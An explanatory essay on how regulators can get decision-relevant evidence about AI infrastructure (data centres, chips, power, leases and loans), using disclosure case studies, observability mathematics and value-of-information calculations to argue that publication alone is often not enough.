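# Overseeing AI infrastructure: who holds the evidence, who can act on it, and why publication is not enough

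## What AI infrastructure is and who takes decisions about it

AI infrastructure is the physical and financial base on which companies build and run artificial intelligence: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the power connections that supply those centres, the cloud services that rent out computing capacity, and the borrowing that pays for it all. Governments now have to take decisions about this infrastructure when they approve power lines, grant tax relief, review mergers and watch for risks to the financial system. These decisions depend on facts about the equipment, such as how much of it is in use. Private firms hold most of those facts, but each holds only some of them. Overseeing AI infrastructure therefore largely means getting particular records to the officials who need them, which publishing more information does not always achieve.

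Spending on AI infrastructure has grown quickly. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) at as much as $828 billion for 2026. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, and the AI share is unknown. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The share is much higher in the United States, where *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres at 4.7% of electricity use in 2024 and projects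 11.8% for 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%.

Training is the computation that teaches an AI model by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a user. A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network, so its customers don't need to own the machines. A colocation company rents out a building, with power and cooling, to tenants who install their own computers. A hyperscaler is one of the few firms that run data centres on the largest scale, for customers or for themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and Tencent among the hyperscalers.

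### From the chip maker to the customer

A site in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example because different organisations handle nearly every link in the chain. It is the most advanced location of Stargate, a data-centre programme of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI and last updated on 1 November 2026, estimates that the site has 824 megawatts of power for its computers alone and cost $31.2 billion.

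Nvidia designed the chips in the site's eight buildings, and Oracle bought them. The sale leaves an order, an invoice and a shipment record, which show the model, number, price, date and buyer. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that chips are far easier to count than data or algorithms because they are physical goods from a very small number of suppliers. Counting them from outside is still difficult. Market analysts estimate the number of units from suppliers' revenue and production figures and an estimated average price. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, and companies that do this rarely disclose how many they install. Smith and colleagues found no data on how many of these custom chips go abroad, so their central projection assumes that all those shipped worldwide end up in the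 United States.

Chips must be housed in a building. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the Abilene site, and Oracle has leased it for 15 years, according to a news report quoted by the technology writer Siegler. The record at this step is the lease, which sets out the rent, the term, the megawatts on offer and the date each building is due. Landlords often announce a lease but withhold key details. In November 2026 the developer Giga Energy announced a ten-year lease, worth about $1 billion, on a 60-megawatt data centre in Texas. EconoTimes' *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center* describes the tenant only as an American AI cloud provider.

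Oracle, the cloud provider here, runs the chips, rents their computing power to OpenAI, and keeps usage logs that it can use for billing. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had until then relied entirely on Microsoft's infrastructure and was unhappy with how much capacity it could get.

OpenAI decides what the chip does on a given day. Its job records separate training from inference, a distinction Oracle would have to work out from patterns of use. The customer at the end of the chain might be an insurance company that pays OpenAI to summarise claims. OpenAI typically bills such a customer by the token, a fragment of a word that developers use as their unit of sale. The bill shows the volume and price, but not which data centre did the work or how busy it was.

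The electricity utility is one of two other parties alongside this chain. Before a data centre opens, its developer files a connection request stating the most power the site may ever draw, and once the site is running, a meter records its actual use. That figure includes cooling and lighting as well as computing, and a reading for the whole site cannot be used to tell a busy chip from an idle one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that the Abilene site runs on a mixture of grid power and gas burned on site, and that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will use their own gas plants. The utility's meter does not record the electricity a site consumes from such plants, so the plant's operator holds those figures.

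The other party is the lender. According to TechSpot, Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity for the Abilene buildings, and JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans. A loan agreement contains covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping income above some multiple of its debt payments or sending the bank regular accounts. Lenders may also want to see the customer's contract, because the customer's payments will often repay the loan. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI chips, was seeking to borrow $4.3 billion against its contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. A bank that sees such accounts and contracts can know more about a data centre's finances than any public official does.

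Elsewhere, one firm often fills several of these roles. On the plot next to Stargate, Microsoft owns the chips for a new data centre and will probably use them itself, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. OpenAI has also leased directly from a landlord, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Hyperscalers are sometimes tenants too. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because capacity from outside suppliers was late, as Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX*. A chip supplier may also become a financier. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a possible guarantee that would give Nvidia a direct stake in whether its customer's landlord gets paid.

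The evidence available depends partly on whether the supplier and the user of the infrastructure are separate companies. When Oracle rents to OpenAI, both companies have a copy of the contract, and each has a reason to check the other's numbers. If Microsoft supplies itself, there may be no lease or external invoice, only internal accounts in whatever form suits the company. Asking who plays a given role at a given site is therefore safer than assuming that "the cloud provider" or "the developer" will have the record.

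### Four questions and the decisions that depend on them

Most of what public authorities want to know about this equipment concerns four things: whether the capacity is in use, what it costs, who controls it and how it affects the grid.

Utilisation, the share of installed computing capacity in use, matters when governments decide on subsidies. Governments already pay for domestic chip production and for access to computing by users outside the big technology companies, as Sastry and colleagues describe, and a legislature may also consider tax relief for new data centres. If existing machines stand idle for much of the day, subsidising more of them may be a poor use of public money, and a scheme that opens the idle hours to universities might do more good. The case for building is stronger if the machines are full. The subsidy request is not enough to establish how heavily they are used,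 because the applicant has an interest in the answer.

Cost matters most to the authorities that judge financial risk. The IEA observes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets. In the third quarter of 2026, all but Microsoft of the five big spenders that Quiroz-Gutierrez follows spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in as cash. A central bank or financial supervisor has to judge whether the rents and fees along the chain will cover the loans, which requires actual prices and contract terms. Published figures can be far from accurate. TechSpot reported that Oracle had committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for Abilene, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire site. The price may have changed or one of the figures may be wrong, and Oracle's invoices would show which.

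Competition authorities are concerned with control. They review mergers and look for concentration, the degree to which a few firms control the supply of something. Heim and colleagues note that by early 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK Competition and Markets Authority had both opened inquiries into ties between AI developers and large cloud companies. Ownership is a weak guide to control. Oracle has the use of the Abilene buildings through a 15-year lease but does not own them, and OpenAI takes the computing power produced there while owning neither the buildings nor the chips. An official reviewing the purchase of a cloud company would need to see the company's capacity contracts and any guarantees behind its debts, because a list of building owners could miss most of the control the buyer was acquiring.

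Grid burden is the demand, reliability risk and cost that data centres place on an electricity system and its other customers. A utility regulator must consider it when deciding whether to approve a new power line for a large load, the industry's term for a customer big enough to affect grid planning. The connection request states a maximum, but the IEA warns that developers often oversize their connections and then fill the building with servers gradually, which leaves the true peak uncertain. Smith and colleagues put average use at around half of the connection capacity, but note that this figure is poorly documented. The average alone is not enough to determine the size of the line, because the line must carry the peak. If the line is built for a peak that never comes, somebody has to pay for the unused capacity, possibly households.

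| Question | Decision that turns on it | Who usually decides | Useful records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the capacity used? | Granting a subsidy | Legislature or development agency | Usage logs, job records | Cloud provider, AI developer |
| What does it cost? | Judging financial risk | Central bank or financial supervisor | Invoices, leases, loan agreements | Chip buyer, landlord, lender |
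| Who controls it? | Reviewing a merger | Competition authority | Shipment records, capacity contracts, guarantees | Chip maker, cloud provider, investors |
| What does it do to the grid? | Approving a power line | Utility regulator | Connection requests, meter readings, output of on-site plants | Utility, data-centre operator |

The questions overlap because how hard the chips work affects both how much power they draw and whether they bring in enough money to repay the bank. One usage log could therefore interest three or four authorities, none of which would ordinarily receive it.

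### Where the records are and where the decisions are

The evidence holder, meaning whoever has the original record, is nearly always a company, and it usually does not disclose that record. Listed companies do publish accounts, and utilities report to their regulators. But the accounts combine hundreds of sites, and the utilities' reports do not cover what happens on the customer's side of the meter.

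Government researchers have access to little more evidence than anyone else. Smith and colleagues work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the US Department of Energy supported their study. They depended on commercial market analysts for shipment data and relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry to learn how the machines behave. They write that there was "little-to-no measured data" to verify the utilisation rates in their previous edition. Their projections depend heavily on such guesses. When they raise the assumed utilisation and idle power draw of inference servers by ten percentage points each, projected US consumption in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours. The difference is more than two-thirds of what all American data centres used in 2024.

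Estimates differ even for the recent past. The Energy Institute, a professional body, puts US data-centre consumption in 2025 at nearly 313 terawatt-hours, as McCarthy reports for the news site Canary Media. Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies roughly 234 terawatt-hours for the same year. Some of the gap may come from scope (the laboratory leaves out cryptocurrency mining, for example), but knowing this is little help to a planner who has to choose a figure.

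Outsiders have to rely on public evidence. Epoch AI estimated when each building at Abilene began operating by checking satellite photographs for cooling equipment and for many neatly parked cars, which it treated as a sign of completion. It also used permit filings and Oracle's statement, on a September 2026 earnings call, that six of the eight buildings had reached the customer. It had no announcement for the last two, so it assumed they would take as long as an earlier building had. This careful work is probably close to the truth about construction, but it cannot establish whether the chips are in use, what OpenAI pays for them or what Oracle has promised its landlord. The companies could answer these questions from their own files, but outside an investigation or a specific reporting rule, they usually have no duty to show those files to the authority whose decision depends on them.

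## What public disclosure does, and when it fails or backfires

Public disclosure can give outsiders facts they lack by making information available to anyone, whether by legal duty or by choice. In a mandatory filing, the law specifies what a firm must publish and when, as it does for listed companies' reports to investors. In voluntary reporting, the firm makes those choices, as Oracle did when it mentioned its progress at Abilene on an earnings call. An authority can also collect records from individual firms and publish only aggregate statistics, as the European Union does with its register of data centres. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request documents that a public body holds.

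These forms of disclosure cannot replace one another. A bank cannot use a national total to learn about one borrower, and a request to a government office cannot produce a record that never left the company. One form can also turn into another. If a firm gives a report to a city, someone may later obtain it by request, so a cautious firm will assume that anything it sends to an official could become public.

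### How publication is supposed to work

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies that require organisations to publish specific facts, from car rollover ratings to company accounts. They describe a cycle in which an organisation publishes a fact, a user reads it and makes a different choice, and the organisation notices and changes its conduct. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles County post a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance. A diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, and an owner who loses enough diners has a reason to clean the kitchen.

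The cycle can fail at the start if the published fact is wrong or incomplete. Disclosure rules are negotiated between people who want the information and firms that would rather withhold it, and the firms then look for loopholes. The American energy company Enron hid huge losses while subject to the country's oldest and most trusted disclosure system.

Disclosure can also fail because people don't read or understand what is published. They spend limited time on each decision, so they tend to use new information only if it seems valuable, is available where they already make the choice, and is easy to understand. Since 1983, American employers have had to inform workers about hazardous chemicals, using technical data sheets. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained.

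A worker who understands the sheet may still be unable to act on it, because changing jobs is hard and so is persuading a manager to buy a different chemical. Electricity customers are often in the same position. A household that learns from a published report that data centres have raised its bill usually cannot switch to a grid without them.

Finally, the discloser may respond in a way that does no good. Fung and colleagues imagine nutrition labels that lead shoppers to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels would change what people bought but fail in their aim of reducing heart disease. Similarly, a data-centre operator whose published utilisation looked poor could raise it by running jobs that nobody needs.

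### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is the usual example of publication that changed what companies did. Factories and other industrial sites that make or use listed chemicals above a threshold quantity must report each year how much of each they release, send elsewhere or manage as waste. The reporting rule does not limit those releases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each site, and its preliminary data for 2024 cover more than 21,000 sites (EPA, 2025).

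Reported releases fell by 54% from 1998 to 2023, according to the EPA, while the American economy grew by 74%. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, cites an earlier fall of 42% from a 1988 baseline, counting only the chemicals on the original list.

There is some evidence that publishing emissions figures helped bring down reported emissions. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day their figures came out later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Here the users of the figures were investors, who could sell shares far more easily than neighbours could move house.

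It is unclear how much of the total decline is due to disclosure. The figures are industry's own estimates. They sometimes greatly understate pollution and leave out whole industries, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in pollution. The reported fall for 2004 came mainly from a new way of counting mining waste, and without that change releases would have risen slightly, according to OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*. Releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, and EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes the largest part of that fall to metal mines putting less waste on land. The agency says production rates, raw materials and pollution-control technology also affect the trend.

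The Mackinac Center credits the decline mostly to productivity and better technology, and the Mercatus Center, another market-oriented research group, complained that the EPA had never properly examined what the programme achieved. The inventory probably influenced some companies, but we can't tell from the 54% how large that effect was. The inventory also didn't depend on the public alone, since Fung and colleagues list regulators among its users.

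### Self-reports that turn into advertising

The inventory at least collects the same quantities from every site. A recent study of AI suppliers found that open-ended questions, which firms can answer as they like, give much weaker results. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that sell AI systems to fill in a FactSheet of 23 open questions on topics such as training data, testing and intended use. Governments wanted to use the answers to help decide which systems were safe to buy. The coalition also put completed sheets in a public, searchable registry.

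In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, with 16 sheets getting full marks. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark. No performance results appeared in 21 sheets, although 18 of those named a measure of performance. One supplier claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot check. Another wrote that its product would "revolutionize government operations".

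The interviews explain much of this. The registry served as advertising, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Suppliers also worried about competitors. One assumed that a competitor could get anything it wrote to a government through a public-records request, and another refused to describe its methods because they were its "edge". Some didn't know the answers because they had built their product on another company's model.

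The scores measure how much each sheet disclosed, not whether it was true, and the sample comes from a single coalition. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the sheets still worked quite well as the start of a conversation in which an official could ask what a vague answer meant. One official recalled a supplier that answered imperfectly but in good faith because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. A data-centre company that publishes a utilisation rate has similar incentives and can pick the most flattering definition. An official who can ask for the underlying log is in a much better position to check the figure than someone reading the press release.

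### Price lists that rivals can read

Publication can also do harm when it works exactly as designed, because the readers include competitors. In a market with few sellers, each would earn more if all kept prices high, but each is tempted to win customers with a quiet discount. The model in Luco (2019), *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, shows what happens when discounts stop being quiet. Stripped of its detail, it says that a seller will stick to the high price if

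C ≥ wD + (1 − w)N.

Here C is its profit when everyone keeps prices high, D is its larger profit while it undercuts the others unnoticed, and N is its profit under ordinary competition, once the others have found out and cut their prices too. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the seller counts the time before discovery. Suppose C is 10, D is 16 and N is 6. If w is one half, undercutting is worth 11, which is more than C, so the high price collapses. If publication speeds up discovery and w falls to one fifth, undercutting is worth only 8, so the high price holds without any agreement. Informed customers have the opposite effect, because a price cut attracts more of them and so raises D.

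Denmark tried public disclosure in 1993 with the prices of ready-mixed concrete, which sellers cannot carry much more than twenty miles. The competition authority believed that secret discounts, typically a quarter or more off the list price, kept buyers from knowing what others paid. It collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants and printed each plant's prices in its newsletter. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average concrete prices rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

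The first figures came out on 8 April, and prices around Aarhus rose by 20 to 25% between April and July. Prices at the four plants there had differed by as much as 30% around their average, but they converged to within about 2 to 4%, and the largest discounts disappeared. A building recovery was under way, but it probably doesn't explain the increase, because the industry was producing less than in 1991 and had plenty of spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after observing that list and actual prices had moved closer only because actual prices had risen.

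Albaek and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. They had seven rounds of prices, none from before the policy began or from regions it did not cover, so they could rule out rival explanations only by argument. But they also cite studies of American rail freight, where rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of individual contracts.

Chile supplies a better test. In 2012 the government made petrol stations post their prices on a public website and update them within fifteen minutes of any change at the pump. The website covered Santiago from March and reached the rest of the country in stages by July, so Luco could compare stations already in the system with those not yet in it. Margins rose by about 9% on average. They rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest, a difference that seems to come from how much local drivers searched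 for prices on a smartphone app. Luco estimates that the average station gained about $27,000 in 2013. A driver who always picked the cheapest station nearby, instead of one at random, would have saved between $8 and $38 a year.

The Chilean study has limits too. Every region was in the system within five months, which left no comparison group after that, although the result barely changes when Luco drops the later data. The study has no figures for how much petrol each station sold. The app's records don't show whether a search came from a driver looking for a bargain or a station manager checking on a rival, and the link between searching and margins is only a correlation.

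German drivers had the opposite experience. From September 2013, every filling station had to report price changes immediately to a central database, which passed them free to the makers of price-comparison apps. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, used French stations as a comparison and found that petrol prices fell by about 2.7% and diesel by 1.8%, though the effect later settled at between 1 and 2%. Those are small shares of the pump price, but Montag notes that stations' margins were only about 10 euro cents a litre and that most of the rest was tax and crude oil. Prices on Italian motorways also fell, by one cent a litre or about a fifth of the stations' margins, when regulators put up signs comparing prices at nearby stations, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How to drive down gas prices*.

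The German result fits the model. The big oil companies already made their stations check local rivals' prices several times a day, so drivers learned much more from the database than sellers did. The published version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), concludes that disclosure is most likely to help where buyers know little beforehand, there are many sellers, and campaigns draw attention to the data. But early success may not last. Luco cites work on Perth, Australia, where stations had to report their prices to the authorities a day ahead and took twelve years to learn to use the system to run an effective cartel.

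None of these markets is much like computing, but the German conditions are a reason for caution about publishing the price of each cloud or chip contract. Computing has few large sellers, and a buyer on the scale of OpenAI can ask all of them for quotes, so it would probably learn less from a public price list than the sellers would learn about each other. The danger may be smaller than in concrete, because contracts differ in chips, length and location, and a single very large order gives sellers a strong incentive to undercut each other.

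Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing, because competitors, the people affected and the wider public need different information. They also warn against accepting a firm's trade secrecy claim at face value, since secrecy can hide poor conduct. The Danish authority could have used the invoices without publishing the newsletter. After its last publication, it kept collecting prices from the two largest producers without publishing them.

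### Giving a public figure too much weight

A published number can also mislead people who read it correctly and know how uncertain it is. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made this argument in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with central banks and financial markets in mind. Each person in their model chooses an action and wants it to be close to the truth, but also close to what everyone else does. An investor cares what a bond is really worth and also what others will pay for it. If r, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching the others, the best choice is

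action = (1 − r) × (best guess of the truth) + r × (best guess of the average action).

Everyone sees the same public signal, with precision α, and each person also has a private signal, with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error, so higher precision means a better signal. Someone who only wanted to be right would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). People in the model give it a larger weight, α/(α + (1 − r)β), because it also helps them predict what others, who have seen it too, will do. Errors in the private signals cancel out across the crowd, but an error in the public signal shifts everyone in the same direction.

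Morris and Shin treat matching the crowd as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. Society as a whole therefore benefits only from actions that are close to the truth, and its expected loss, measured as the average squared distance from the truth, is

loss = (α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)².

With r at three quarters and β at 1, the results are as follows.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight that would be most accurate | Weight people give it | Loss |
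|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.68 |

In the model, an imprecise published figure leaves people worse off than no figure. Adding a margin of error would not help, because people in the model already know how imprecise the figure is.

Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the paper, read properly, favours transparency. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if r is above one half and α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. That limit is highest when r is three quarters, where it equals β/8. More precision can therefore hurt only when the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information, which Svensson thought unlikely for a central bank. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than no public signal. The algebra on both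 sides is sound, so the disagreement is about which numbers are realistic.

For AI infrastructure, whether a rough public estimate helps or harms depends on who uses it. A utility sizing a power line gains little by matching another utility's guess, so r is near zero and even a rough public forecast is useful. Disclosure could more plausibly backfire with lenders. A bank that has seen a data centre's accounts has good private information, but if it plans to sell the loan, it must also consider what other banks believe. A crude published estimate of how busy the industry's chips are could then move the loan's price more than the estimate's accuracy justifies.

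## What makes information usable for a decision

The usefulness of information depends on who receives it and what they have to decide. The same published estimate can help a utility and mislead a bank. Decision-relevant observability means that a competent decision-maker receives reliable information that could change its decision, in a usable form and in time to use it. A competent decision-maker is a person or body with the legal power, expertise, staff and time to act on the evidence. The term is not established, but it combines ideas from control engineering, research on online platforms and decision theory.

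### Observability in engineering

Engineers who control an aircraft or a power grid cannot put a sensor on everything that matters. A system's state is the set of facts that determine how it will behave next, and its outputs are the quantities engineers can measure. The system is observable if they can work out the state by watching the outputs over time. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines this exactly. A system is completely observable if there is no way to split its state into two parts, one of which affects neither the outputs nor the other part.

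Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre shuts down while a single meter records its total power. The power its computers draw halves every minute, while the power its cooling draws falls by only a tenth. The meter shows 100 megawatts at first and 62 a minute later. If c is the computers' share at the start and k is the cooling's, then

c + k = 100

0.5c + 0.9k = 62

which gives 70 megawatts for the computers and 30 for the cooling. One meter was enough to separate the two loads because they changed at different rates. If both had halved every minute, the second reading would have been 50 whatever the split, and further readings would have been no help either.

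The general test counts independent equations. Let n be the number of unknown quantities, A the matrix that turns one minute's values into the next minute's, and C the matrix that turns each minute's values into measurements. Engineers stack C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, and the system is observable if the stack has rank n, meaning it contains n independent equations. In the example, the rows are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.9), so the rank is two. If the rates were equal, the rows would be (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the rank would be one.

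Decision-makers seldom need to know the whole state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether engineers can recover just the quantities they care about. If the matrix F picks out those quantities, the test is whether adding F's rows to the stack leaves its rank unchanged. In the data centre where both loads halve every minute, total power passes this test and the split between computers and cooling fails it. The meter is therefore useful to a grid planner but useless to someone who wants to know how hard the chips are working. Estimators for specific quantities can also be much smaller. In one ten-variable network, an estimator for a single target had to track two variables, compared with eight for a full reconstruction.

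The mathematics holds only if engineers know how the parts of the system affect one another and the sensors are accurate, and neither condition is safe to assume when the evidence is a company's reports. But it does show that an authority can learn enough with much less than full access, provided somebody has first decided what it needs to know. Kalman also proved that some parts of a system can be observed but not changed by any available input. Similarly, an official may be able to monitor a data centre's effect on the grid but have no say over its connection.

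### Observability of online platforms

In *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) apply the word "observability", without the mathematics, to companies such as YouTube, Airbnb and Facebook. A platform's behaviour comes from several algorithms, the company's policies and the reactions of millions of users, so a regulator with full access to the source code might still not understand it. They think that calls for transparency treat the platform as a box that someone only has to open. They prefer "observability" because it directs attention to the conditions under which someone can observe the platform.

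Rieder and Hofmann propose three principles. Observers should study a platform's effects on society as well as its algorithms. They should watch continuously, because platforms change too quickly for the "snapshot logic" of most audits. And they need money, technical skill and lasting institutions, since access to data is of little use to people who cannot analyse it. Rieder and Hofmann draw here on Mark Bovens, who argued that openness alone is not accountability because it doesn't guarantee that any particular body will examine what is open.

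The last two principles carry over easily to AI infrastructure. A developer can move a training job between sites, so last year's utilisation rate may be a poor guide to this year's. Reading a loan agreement also takes quite different skills from reading a usage log.

Platform observability and decision-relevant observability differ, however, in how they choose questions. In *Outside the Black Box*, which examines the European Union's Digital Services Act, Leerssen notes that Rieder and Hofmann want broad access to data without deciding in advance which questions to answer. Decision-relevant observability starts with a decision and then identifies the records it requires. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, come closer to that approach, although they also draw on platform observability. Their auditors turn a vague risk, such as harm to mental well-being, into a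 scenario that specifies the group affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved, and only then choose what to measure.

### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theory can put a number on how useful a record is. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it:

value = Σ P(s) × max E[payoff of a, given s] − max E[payoff of a]

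Here s is a possible signal, P(s) is its probability, a is an action, E is the expected value, and "max" means the decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The sum runs over every possible signal.

A hypothetical regulator must approve or refuse a grid upgrade for a planned data centre. There is a 70% chance that the load will arrive. With the upgrade, society gains $400 million if the load arrives and loses $600 million if it does not. Refusal yields zero. With no more information, the expected value of approval is 0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 600 = $100 million, so the regulator should approve. The break-even probability is 60%, because 0.6 × 400 equals 0.4 × 600.

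A regulator who knew for certain whether the load would arrive would approve only when it was coming. That is worth 0.7 × $400 million = $280 million, or $180 million more than deciding without the information. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307* course teaches that no information is worth more than perfect information, so no record about this load can be worth more than $180 million to the regulator.

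Suppose the regulator can see a confidential contract between the data centre and its main customer. The contract looks favourable in 80% of cases where the load will arrive and unfavourable in 80% of cases where it won't. It will look favourable with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the chance of the load arriving then rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. If it looks unfavourable, the chance falls to 0.14/0.38, or about 37%, which is below the break-even point, so the regulator should refuse. Suppose the regulator instead sees a published regional average of how often planned data centres get built, which is right 55% of the time. An unfavourable average lowers the chance only to about 66%, so the regulator should still approve.

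| Information | Chance of load after a favourable signal | Chance of load after an unfavourable signal | Choice after an unfavourable signal | Expected payoff | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% (no signal) | 70% (no signal) | Approve (no signal) | $100m | n/a |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | Refuse | $280m | $180m |
| Confidential contract, right 80% of the time | 90% | 37% | Refuse | $188m | $88m |
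| Published average, right 55% of the time | 74% | 66% | Approve | $100m | $0 |

The contract's value comes entirely from the cases where it changes the regulator's choice. It has a 24% chance of preventing a $600 million loss, for an expected benefit of $144 million. It also has a 14% chance of leading the regulator to refuse a load that would have come, for an expected cost of $56 million. The net value is $88 million, so the contract is well worth having, even though more than a third of the refusals it prompts will be mistakes.

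One missing fact can be worth far more than another to the same decision. Howard (1983), in a paper first published in 1967, considers a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing that bid would double the company's expected profit and is worth 27 times as much as knowing its own costs. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. An authority that asks for whatever is easiest to obtain may therefore pursue the less valuable fact.

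### When free information cannot hurt

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who picks the best action after seeing the information cannot expect to do worse than someone who picks before seeing it, because they can still pick the same action whatever the information turns out to be. Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier, in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

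This supports openness in general only under assumptions that publication can break. One is that observing something does not change it. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves it useless. Denmark's competition authority had a similar problem when it published the prices of concrete and they rose. Even private inspection can change a company's behaviour if the company knows an official is reading its invoices.

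Good also assumed that the decision-maker will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best action. A regulator who approved after every favourable regional average and refused after every unfavourable one would expect to gain only $73 million, $27 million less than by ignoring the averages. The theorem also requires definite probabilities, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise. A real regulator may be able to say only that the chance of the load arriving is between 50% and 80%. The better choice changes from refusal to approval as the chance rises within that range.

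### Five conditions

The formula leads to five conditions for useful information: it must be relevant, reliable, timely, in a usable form, and received by someone with the power to act on it. Information that fails any one of these conditions can have no value.

Information is relevant if at least one possible result would change the choice. The published average is irrelevant to this regulator, but it would be relevant to one who began with a 60% chance of the load arriving. An unfavourable average would then be enough to justify refusal, and the average would be worth $24 million. Weak evidence is most useful to people who are close to undecided, and this average has some value when the starting probability is between about 55% and 65%.

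Accurate information can still be unusable if it leaves out what the decision depends on. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) describe a government that knows exactly what people earn but not how AI agents choose working hours for them. They construct pairs of economies that have the same income statistics but in which a tax reform affects people's welfare differently. Better income data would not tell the government which economy it was in. The government would need a record of how the agents choose.

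A record has to be reliable enough before it has any value to the regulator. If it is right with probability q whether or not the load is coming, and q is at least one half, its value in millions of dollars is 460q − 280, or zero if that is negative. It must therefore be right more than about 61% of the time to be worth anything. An overall accuracy rate can mislead. In this example, a developer who produced a promising contract for every project would be right 70% of the time, but its contracts would be worth nothing because they would look the same whether or not the load was coming. The regulator needs to know how often promising contracts precede loads that never arrive, which is hard to learn from the applicant.

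Information loses value the later it arrives, and can eventually become worthless. Suppose the regulator approves the upgrade and the contract arrives during construction, when cancelling would waste the s million dollars already spent. The contract is then worth 88 − 0.38s million dollars, because there is a 38% chance that it looks unfavourable and prompts a cancellation. With $100 million spent, it is worth $50 million. Once about $232 million has been spent, it is worth nothing, because the regulator would do better to finish the upgrade even if the contract looked unfavourable. A very reliable record can arrive later and still be useful. Perfect information, for example, would be worth $90 million even with $300 million spent.

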